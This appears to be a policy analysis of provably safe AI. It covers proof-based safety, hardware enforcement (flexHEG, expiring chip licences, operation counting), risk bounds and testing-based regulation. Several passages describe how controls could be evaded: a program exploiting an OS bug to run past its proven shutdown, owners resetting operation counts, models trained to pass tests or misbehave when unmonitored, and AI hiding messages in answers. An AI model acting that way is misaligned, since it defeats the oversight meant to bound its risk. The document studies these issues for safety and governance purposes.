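A proof can be shorter when the system has useful structure. If a counter starts at zero and always goes up by two, one line of reasoning shows that it will never reach an odd number. Many complex systems have no known structure that allows such a proof. A system without a proof may still be safe, so a law that required one would ban some safe systems along with the unsafe ones.

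Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems out of small parts whose proofs are easy to find, as good programmers already do informally. This is reasonable for new software, but it does not help the owner of an existing language model, which nobody designed with proofs in mind.

### Flaws that a capable adversary would find

The second step assumes that a capable AI will find any violation that is possible. Cryptography is a counterexample. An intruder could in principle guess the 128-bit key that protects a computer, so no one can prove that an intruder without the key will never get in. But at a billion billion guesses per second, finding the key would take about 5 trillion years on average, so the computer is safe against guessing in practice.

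Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme depends on cryptographic keys, so it cannot avoid this kind of risk. Cryptographers can prove that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success, usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro call for research on proving that unwanted outcomes have probabilities below a set limit. Such a proof would give good protection, but their argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI relies on a stronger claim, that those outcomes are impossible.

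Most systems are much easier to break into than a well-chosen key is to guess, and recent evidence supports the second step for these systems. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reports on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had considered likely threats to the network and reviewed its security design, and it had not deliberately left a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

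The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company, but they do show that capable AI can find flaws that the designers neither intended nor noticed. As the older model's failure illustrates, a flaw can survive many attacks until a stronger attacker finds it, which is a good reason not to rely on a clean test result.

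The institute did not test a network with proven software, so the results don't show how much a proof would have helped. A proof could have ruled out the flaws that its specification and its model of the system covered.

### Attacks from outside the model

The completeness theorem applies to a formal description of a machine, and an attacker can exploit flaws in the physical machine that the description omits. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* gives the example of a program with a proof that it will switch itself off within a day. When run, the program uses a bug in the operating system to rewrite itself and continues past the deadline. The proof contains no mistake, but the formal description it relies on omits the bug.

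Hardware can fail in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge, in a chip. Each time a rarely used instruction runs, the capacitor gains a little charge, until it opens a way into the system. A description of the chip as ones and zeros would not include the charge, so a proof based on that description would not rule out the attack. As defenses, Tegmark and Omohundro propose protected factories and chips that are easier to inspect.

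Omohundro discusses a similar weakness in memory chips, where reading certain cells repeatedly can change the contents of others. He proposes having AI write code that provably never reads memory this way. This works because engineers already know about the weakness and can add it to the model, which they can't do for weaknesses nobody has discovered.

As a more modest test of whether proofs can cover physical objects, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to 10,000 dollars that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried it or the attempt would have failed. Failure would count heavily against the whole scheme, but success would not show that it is feasible, because a lock is far simpler than a data centre.

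The Zero Energy results therefore support the argument for proof but also expose its main weakness. An AI's ability to find flaws that its opponents overlooked is a reason to want proven software. But if the software is proven, the same AI has a reason to look for whatever the world model leaves out. Proof would still make the AI's task harder by removing the flaws that the model covers.

### A softer demand in Tegmark's later statements

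Tegmark has proposed weaker legal requirements than those in the 2023 paper. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) proposed making AGI illegal unless it had provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. Two years later he debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. There he proposed requiring companies to supply quantitative evidence of safety and having independent experts decide whether it was good enough. He modeled this on nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

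Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific claims about engines and other parts, not for proof that an aircraft will never crash. Mathematicians do prove negatives like the one in the travel contract, but only within a formal model. Ball's point is stronger for aircraft and AI systems in the real world. Tegmark largely agreed with Ball's description of aviation and replied that regulators should set the overall target, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let companies decide how to meet it.

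In the debate, Tegmark asked lawmakers for a limit on risk. Developers could show that they met it with a machine-checked proof, or with test data, engineering calculations and expert judgement instead. Tegmark had not given up the technical goal, since in a November 2025 talk he still urged developers not to deploy their most powerful neural networks.

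## How chips could refuse to run uncertified AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme needs hardware that refuses to run code lacking a safety proof. No AI chip does this today, but some already reject other unapproved code. Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, will not start unless its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, passes an authenticity check. A proof requirement would extend this kind of check to the AI systems customers run.

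### From a proof to a refusal

The check would use two standard tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. With these tools, a chip could enforce a proof requirement in five steps:

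1. A developer submits a program and its safety proof to an accredited verifier, an organisation that a public authority has approved for this work.
2. The verifier runs the proof checker and examines the specification and the world model.
3. If the verifier is satisfied, it signs a certificate containing the program's hash, the specification and an expiry date.
4. When someone loads the program, the chip checks the signature with a public key built into the hardware. It also computes the program's hash and compares it with the one in the certificate.
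5. If everything matches and the certificate is still valid, the chip runs the program. Otherwise it stops.

The hash has to cover everything that determines how the program behaves, including a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training). A developer who changed a single weight after certification would then need a new certificate. If the certified program were a general tool for running AI models, and the hash left out the models, the chip would run any model that someone gave the tool. An agent that downloads and runs new code creates the same problem. The verifier would have to reject such programs, or the chip would have to check every new piece of code as it arrived.

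### Checking a proof and checking a signature

In this procedure, the chip confirms that the verifier approved the program, but it doesn't receive the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's version depends less on other people's honesty because the hardware checks the proof itself.

| | Chip checks the proof | Chip checks a signature |
|---|---|---|
| **What the chip needs** | The program, specification, world model, proof and proof checker | The program, certificate and public key |
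| **What a pass establishes** | The program meets the specification according to the world model | The holder of the private key approved this program |
| **What could let an unsafe program through** | A bad specification or world model, or a flaw in the chip or checker | Any of these, a careless or corrupt verifier, or a stolen key |

Checking a signature takes very little hardware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) estimates that a suitable circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, on a chip that has 80 billion. A proof checker can be small too, but nobody knows how long a proof about a powerful AI system would be, or how much time a chip would need to check it.

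Even a chip that checks proofs would need a signature to recognise approved specifications. Someone with authority would have to choose those specifications, or developers could prove something trivial.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are easy to confuse with safety proofs, but they only establish which program ran, and a dangerous program could pass either one. In attestation, a chip signs a report of what software it is running. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that this shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever checks the report. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. IFP, an American think tank, considers such proofs far too expensive for AI at present.

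### The parts of a flexHEG device

The most detailed design for chips that enforce rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the original concept. In the 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple described a secure processor that blocks any code not approved under its rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the devices could do. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering.

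The rules would run on a guarantee processor, a small computer attached to the AI chip. Its design would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden weaknesses. It would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the chip and issue signed records of the chip's work. Because it is a general-purpose computer, it could in principle run a proof checker as well as check signatures.

The guarantee processor must also verify that the AI chip is doing the calculations it reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It could then recheck about one operation in 192, chosen at random. If an owner falsified 1,000 operations, the chance that all of them would go unchecked would be about 0.5 per cent.

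The interlock sits on the path that data and instructions take into the AI chip, and it blocks any program that the guarantee processor rejects. Since nothing can reach the chip by another route, the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the chip's internal design. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Based on Petrie and Aarne's figures, encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power.

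A secure enclosure surrounds all these parts to prevent an owner from bypassing the interlock by connecting a wire to the AI chip. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the device is unplugged. If inspectors visit regularly, the enclosure may only need to show that someone has opened it. A chip that must refuse forbidden work with no inspector present needs a stronger response, such as erasing its keys and burning out its own circuits before the intruder can use it. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. It is less clear how well the enclosure would resist a determined government.

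The last part is a procedure for updating the rules. Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough authorised parties had signed it, for example three out of five. Owners might ignore an update that restricted them, so the processor could stop the AI chip if the rules were more than, say, three months old. In his talk, Dalrymple proposed updates as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an emergency. The updates could arrive over a one-way link that carries no data out of the building. Under a proof requirement, the time between updates would determine how long a program could keep running after someone found a mistake in its world model.

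### Firmware, retrofitted and integrated versions

Engineers could add these functions to chips in three main ways.

| Version | What changes | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The control software on existing chips | About 1 year for basic licensing | Relies on the security already in the chip |
| Retrofitted | Separate components added to existing equipment | 2 to 4 years if they fit in easily | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
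| Integrated | The design of new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years, including replacement of older chips | Needs the chip designer's help |

The two estimates cover different systems. The first, from Petrie's 2024 paper, is for a simple licence check only: three months for a trial version and six for a sturdier one. The second, from Petrie and Aarne, is for a fuller system. A likely starting point is the network card that connects a server to the rest of a data centre, since other companies can make replacements.

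In the third estimate, redesigning the leading chips takes one to four years from when a manufacturer begins serious work, and the new generation then takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in frontier development. If the main chip designers began in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, but an integrated version can no longer meet that goal.

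Progress has also been slower than its supporters hoped. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* said a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures a chip's power use. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari) still placed flexHEG among mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. IFP thinks a three-year programme costing about $30 million could take the technology far enough for industry to finish it.

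### Licences that expire

Offline licensing is a simpler rule that needs no guarantee processor. A chip works only while it has a current operating licence, which is a signed file from a regulator. The owner can deliver the file by any means, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

In Petrie's firmware design, the licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. When the chip starts, it checks that the licence is for this chip and carries the regulator's signature. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can reuse a licence. It then counts down the allowance and stops at zero until it receives another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days at an assumed speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second.

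An expiring licence lets a regulator shut off a chip by not renewing it. A "stop" command would be unreliable because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. If the owner blocked a licence renewal, the chip would shut off when its current licence expired.

However, with eight-day licences, a chip might run for eight more days after the regulator decided to stop it, or longer if the owner had saved up unused licences. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a brief communications failure could then halt legitimate work. A milder version of the switch, which Ansari attributes to RAND, an American research institute, slows the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed, so a one-hour job would take about four days.

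Petrie's 2025 design makes the switch harder to remove by spreading it across the chip. Up to 10,000 small circuits would each control an essential function, such as routing data, and each would need its own authorisation. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Together, the circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

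A licence based on clock cycles unlocks a chip for any program, certified or not, because the chip doesn't check what it is running. The regulator could renew licences only for owners who showed that they had run certified programs, but an uncertified program could still run until the next renewal. A chip can block every uncertified program only if the permission identifies which program may run.

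Petrie and colleagues describe two permissions of that kind. An authority could sign a licence for one particular training run. It could also sign common programs as "safe", and chips would run these even after their general licence had expired. Most chips that only run finished AI models might then need no licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop something new. But Petrie and colleagues warn that permanent approval is risky, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. An approval with an expiry date avoids that risk, but it lets the authority cut off everyone who depends on the program.

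### Counting operations across ten thousand chips

Chips could enforce some rules without anyone judging whether a program is safe. Suppose a rule forbids using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ per second, so they would reach the limit after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. In less than 12 days, they would pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

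After 116 days each chip has performed only 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of the limit, so no chip could detect the breach from its own count. Giving every chip its own limit of 10²² would not work either, because a developer with 20,000 chips could still reach 2 × 10²⁶, and a chip that spent 116 days on small, unrelated jobs would stop unnecessarily.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send a record of past work along with the data. Each interlock keeps a list of all the chips whose work could have influenced its current data, with a count for each. When it sends data to another chip, it sends the list too. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears on both.

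The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With lists, A has entries of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

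The chips exchange results constantly during training, so their lists stay nearly the same. Once the entries on a chip's list add up to 10²⁶ operations, its guarantee processor blocks any further work on that model. If the lists were a minute out of date, the cluster would overshoot by about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the limit. A list of 10,000 chips would take up about 0.3 megabytes, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of the space each entry needs.

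A developer might try to reset the count by saving the partly trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model again as if it were new data. The interlocks could require an auditor's signature on large amounts of outside data, or delay loading it. A three-month delay would slow this evasion but not prevent it. This cluster would need ten runs and nine waits to reach 10²⁷ operations, and the waits would add 27 months to about 38 months of computing.

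The same count could help decide which systems need a safety proof. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which models trained with more than a set amount of computation could run only with particular safeguards. Legislators could require a certificate instead. That would make "sufficiently powerful", which Tegmark and Omohundro left undefined, measurable. However, computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

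### What a chip can measure

A chip can count its operations and use a hash to identify a program. It can also help a trusted server work out where it is. The server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than 1 million dollars over several years.

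Location checks are closer to becoming law than the other mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require ways of tracking advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. The semiconductor industry's association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him they could track the chips. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to a request for comment. Location would matter to a proof requirement if the world model described one particular facility, because the proof might not hold elsewhere.

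Safety is harder to measure because it depends on what happens outside the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for weaknesses in a computer system. The calculations may be the same whether the user plans to fix the weaknesses or exploit them. A chip may also have access to only part of a system, since a developer can train several models separately and combine them later.

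Running a safety test on the chip would help only partly. A flexHEG device could certify that a particular model achieved a certain score on a particular test, without revealing the model or the questions. But a developer could train a model to behave well only on the test. Petrie and colleagues regard making tests robust against such training as a very difficult unsolved problem.

Dalrymple originally planned for chips to apply all the rules themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The 2025 report, which he co-wrote, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. One reason was that nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them against a hostile user. This is again the problem of writing a specification, which better hardware does not solve.

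The chip therefore needs a judgement made elsewhere, in a form it can check. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) makes this division explicit in a proposed system for licensing AI agents. Hardware would establish facts, such as which model ran and how much computing power it used. A separate procedure would decide whether the result was harmful, and people could challenge its findings. The proposal excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms from the licensing system and relies on a separately certified safety limit to prevent them.

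Under a proof requirement, the accredited verifier would judge whether to certify a program. If it approved a bad specification, every chip would still run the program until the certificate expired or an update revoked it.

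## The case for requiring a proven limit on risk

A more moderate law would accept that some risk always remains and limit it. A developer could deploy an AI system above a certain level of danger only after giving a quantitative guarantee that the probability of serious harm was below a threshold society had set. The best such guarantee is a risk bound, a proven upper limit on that probability that holds if the world model is right.

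Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, take this position in their joint paper. They argue that developers of AI above some threshold of risk or capability should have to demonstrate its safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Society could then decide how often it would tolerate accidents of each size. They expect tests alone to be insufficient once systems substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. But most of the paper is a research agenda. It proposes no figure for acceptable risk and no regulator, and it allows that other methods might provide equally good guarantees.

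Individual authors differ on how much to demand. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 scheme would stop powerful hardware from running any unproven program. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the joint paper, is more cautious. She writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach deserves serious investment, but that it might fail and would not deal with every risk from AI. Omohundro commented on her essay that any safety method effective against powerful AI must use formal verification.

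*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a regulator might list the main kinds of risk and set a maximum probability for each. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The developer would have to make a positive case that it met each limit.

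Affirmative safety limits risk without always requiring a formal proof. The developer's case could include proofs, but also tests of the system's behaviour, studies of its internal workings, and evidence about its training and the company's security. In one possible test, the developer would receive 100 models and have to identify, from their internal workings alone, the ones that misbehave when they infer that they are not being monitored.

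### How a proof can limit a probability

An invented example shows how a risk bound works. An AI system controls part of a power grid, and one line is overloaded. Each minute, the number of overloaded lines rises by one with probability 1/3 or falls by one with probability 2/3. The emergency ends if the number reaches 0, and a blackout follows if it reaches 21.

An engineer gives each state a score of 2^(k − 21), where k is the number of overloaded lines, so a blackout (k = 21) scores 1. One more overloaded line doubles the score and one fewer halves it. From a score of s, the average score a minute later is therefore (1/3)(2s) + (2/3)(s/2) = s.

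The average score therefore never rises above its starting value of 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million. Every blackout scores 1, so the chance of a blackout is also less than one in a million, because any chance above 2⁻²⁰ would eventually push the average above its starting value.

Ammann directs a British research programme. In its 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she expects that AI will search for a suitable score for a real grid and that a small, trusted program will check it.

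The engineer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a rise. The same proof works for any probability up to 1/3, because a lower probability only reduces the average score. The world model can therefore specify just this upper limit. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, which means it must include every danger that can arise but may also include some that never do.

This caution weakens the bound. If the engineer allows for a probability of up to 0.4, the same method gives a bound of only about 1 in 3,300. The controller would then fail a legal limit of one in a million, even if the true probability was 1/3.

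Ammann applies the idea to biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without trying to predict the course of an infection. She accepts that this check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The check would not cover a DNA sequence that produces a poison, which would need a different model. Omohundro prefers a list of permitted sequences, chosen by a biosafety board, though the list would block every new sequence until the board approved it.

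Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, calls it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough for this purpose. One of Ammann's own examples shows the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot won some of its matches against people, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the simulation could not support a safety guarantee.

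### Short guarantees, monitors and backup controllers

A guarantee is easier to prove for a short period. In the grid example, the number of overloaded lines rises by at most one a minute, so a blackout is impossible in the first 19 minutes, regardless of the probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. But the risks add up over successive periods, so a limit of one in a million per day becomes about 0.4 per cent over ten years.

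A backup controller can make short guarantees more useful. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. Suppose the grid's backup can end any emergency with up to 10 overloaded lines by disconnecting some customers. The advanced controller may then act only while 9 or fewer lines are overloaded. A minute later, at most 10 can be overloaded, so the backup can still take over. Ammann's version applies the same principle but looks at least two steps ahead.

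Nobody has to understand the advanced controller. The guarantee now depends on the number of overloaded lines rising by at most one a minute and on the backup working with 10 overloaded lines, rather than on the probability of 1/3. However, some customers lose power in emergencies that the advanced controller would have handled without disconnecting anyone.

A runtime monitor checks whether the world model still fits what is happening. If the number of overloaded lines jumped from 8 to 12 in a minute, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and switch to the backup. But the backup can handle only 10 overloaded lines, so the switch would come too late. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup a separate world model, with weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings, and fewer safety rules to follow.

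The guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and monitoring helps to check that it is. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but overlooks this condition in saying that monitoring would be pointless if its supporters really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring cannot help, though, with an error whose first visible sign is the disaster.

### A one-in-a-million bound that supports only one in a hundred

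If the number of overloaded lines is in fact as likely to rise as to fall, and there is no backup, the chance of a blackout is 1 in 21. The proof that the risk is at most one in a million is still valid, but it relies on a wrong world model.

A regulator can allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong. Let b be the proven bound on the risk of harm if the model is right, and q the probability that it is wrong. If the model is wrong, the proof puts no limit on the risk, so in the worst case harm is certain. The overall bound is therefore (1 − q)b + q. If b is one in a million and q is 1 per cent, the overall bound is about 1 per cent.

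| Proven bound if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| 1 in a billion | 1 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 per cent | About 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 9 in a million | About 1 in 100,000 |

Making the world model ten times more reliable reduces the overall bound on risk almost tenfold, but making the proven bound a thousand times stricter barely changes it. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. To meet it, a developer that had proven a bound of 1 in a million would need to be about 99.9991 per cent sure that its world model was right.

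The worst case may be too pessimistic, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If it led to harm only one time in a hundred, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000. But the developer would have to support that figure with evidence from outside the proof, such as trials of the backup. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend that the proof account for uncertainty about the world model, for instance by covering several possible models. That reduces q, but only for alternatives that somebody has thought of.

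A legal threshold therefore has to specify which risk it limits. If it covers only the risk according to the world model, a developer could comply by proving a one-in-a-million bound even if the overall bound were 10,000 times higher. If it covers the overall risk, a proof alone cannot establish compliance, because someone has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Legislators could split a total limit of 10 in a million, for example, into 1 in a million for failures within the model and 9 in a million for errors in the model. Whoever approves the model would then need to focus mostly on the second figure.

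The threshold also needs a time period and a scope. The nuclear limit that Tegmark cited, one meltdown in 10,000 years, applies to each reactor, so a hundred reactors that only just met it would average about one meltdown a century. The limits that Wasil and colleagues suggest for AI apply to each developer, with no time period given. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each developer each year, ten developers could together create a risk of about 0.2 per cent over 20 years.

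In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI, including the lack of risk thresholds and the lack of safety evidence before release. The committee concludes that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable.

### Power grids but not chatbots

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances don't have wildly unpredictable effects. Her examples include managing power grids, supply chains and research projects. She thinks it is a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also doesn't think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

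The joint paper is more ambitious, with examples that include household robots, a medical system that diagnoses patients and advises on treatment, and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. The authors say some of these are far from reality, and the medical system would need a model of the human body.

Ammann would use these methods to contain powerful AI without trying to change its goals. Even then, an AI might hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that met the specification. She suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only whether to give it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one good answer, so she would also accept a limit on the AI's choice among them. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, for example, the choice could convey up to 10 bits.

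Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters argue that guarantees are feasible in well-understood, closed settings, but that they are necessary for powerful AI in general. This matters for legislation because a risk limit for all powerful AI would cover chatbots, for which Ammann doesn't expect a proof. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to a broad benefit. For example, verified software in power and water systems would also protect them against an AI that had no guarantee. That is a good reason to pay for verified infrastructure, but it doesn't show that the developer of a general-purpose system could meet a proven limit. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, doubts that strong guarantees are possible even for simpler physical systems.

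### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a practical attempt to develop these methods. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. According to Ammann, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. That would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

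The programme has changed direction twice because AI improved faster than its leaders expected. In 2025 ARIA (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning the programme needed, then cancelled the competition. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and that he expected them to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. He would probably have chosen no winner. The £18 million went instead towards tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.

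The second change moved the programme's practical work from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying dangerous AI than general-purpose chat. The plan rested on the mistaken assumption that companies might not make such AI openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

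ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish. One of those projects studied medicine supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified the most promising uses. They are now working with companies to build and test AI systems, but ARIA does not report any controller operating under a proven bound yet.

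By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each for teams building verified software. A separate team will attack each finished system. There is good reason to expect some success, because the verified software that an earlier American military programme put on a crewed helicopter withstood sustained attacks.

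Cybersecurity is a sensible choice, because engineers can specify software far more completely than they can describe a supply chain. But success there would be little evidence that anyone can prove a useful risk bound for an AI system acting in the physical world. The programme has about a year left, and Ammann hopes to return to energy and transport as the tools mature.

### Setting a limit that nobody can measure

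The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too immature for good quantitative analysis. Critics of numerical thresholds can build a strong objection on this finding, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against experience. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 per year with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 years of accident-free operation, added up across all similar systems.

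Nuclear engineers face the same problem, but they can measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results. A large neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. A developer could therefore adjust its assumptions until its risk estimate fell below the legal limit, and the regulator would have no data to refute it. The public might then trust an estimate that meant very little.

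Wasil and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk. If the developer has the burden of proof, its inability to calculate the risk is a reason to withhold permission, not to drop the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a numerical limit forces developers to state their assumptions, which regulators and the public can then challenge. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. However, bridge builders could learn from each collapse, and society may not be able to learn from an AI catastrophe that way.

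The reply is convincing as a defence of making developers show their reasoning. But if regulators apply the burden of proof strictly, the limit would ban any system whose risk nobody can calculate, which today would include the leading general-purpose models. If they accept expert judgement where the risk can't be calculated, those models could stay in use, but the legal limit would no longer be proven.

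## The case for mandatory testing instead of proof

A testing law could apply to today's leading AI models immediately, whereas a law requiring proof that risk falls below a strict limit would ban them. Regulators can test a neural network that nobody understands without first writing a formal account of safety or of the world around the system.

Tests are also a good way to show that a danger exists. The AI Security Institute did not need a theory of how GPT-6.2 Astra works to find that it could break into the simulated network Zero Energy. A regulator with the power to stop a release can act on a result like that.

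Testing rules can also change as people learn what goes wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers what happens when a company writes a fixed list of safety requirements for future models. He thinks the requirements that matter little will very likely take up 95 per cent of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own safety policy. A legislature cannot amend a statute as easily as a company can rewrite its policy. A safety specification written into law would be especially rigid, because a proof covers only what the specification mentions, whereas a tester who notices something unexpected can investigate it.

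### Amodei's proposal

Amodei compares the most capable AI models with aircraft, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

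Amodei previously supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how serious the cyber risks had become. He also thinks stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish test results with each significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full version of the risk report, question the company and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Developers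 might look for a lenient evaluator, so an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

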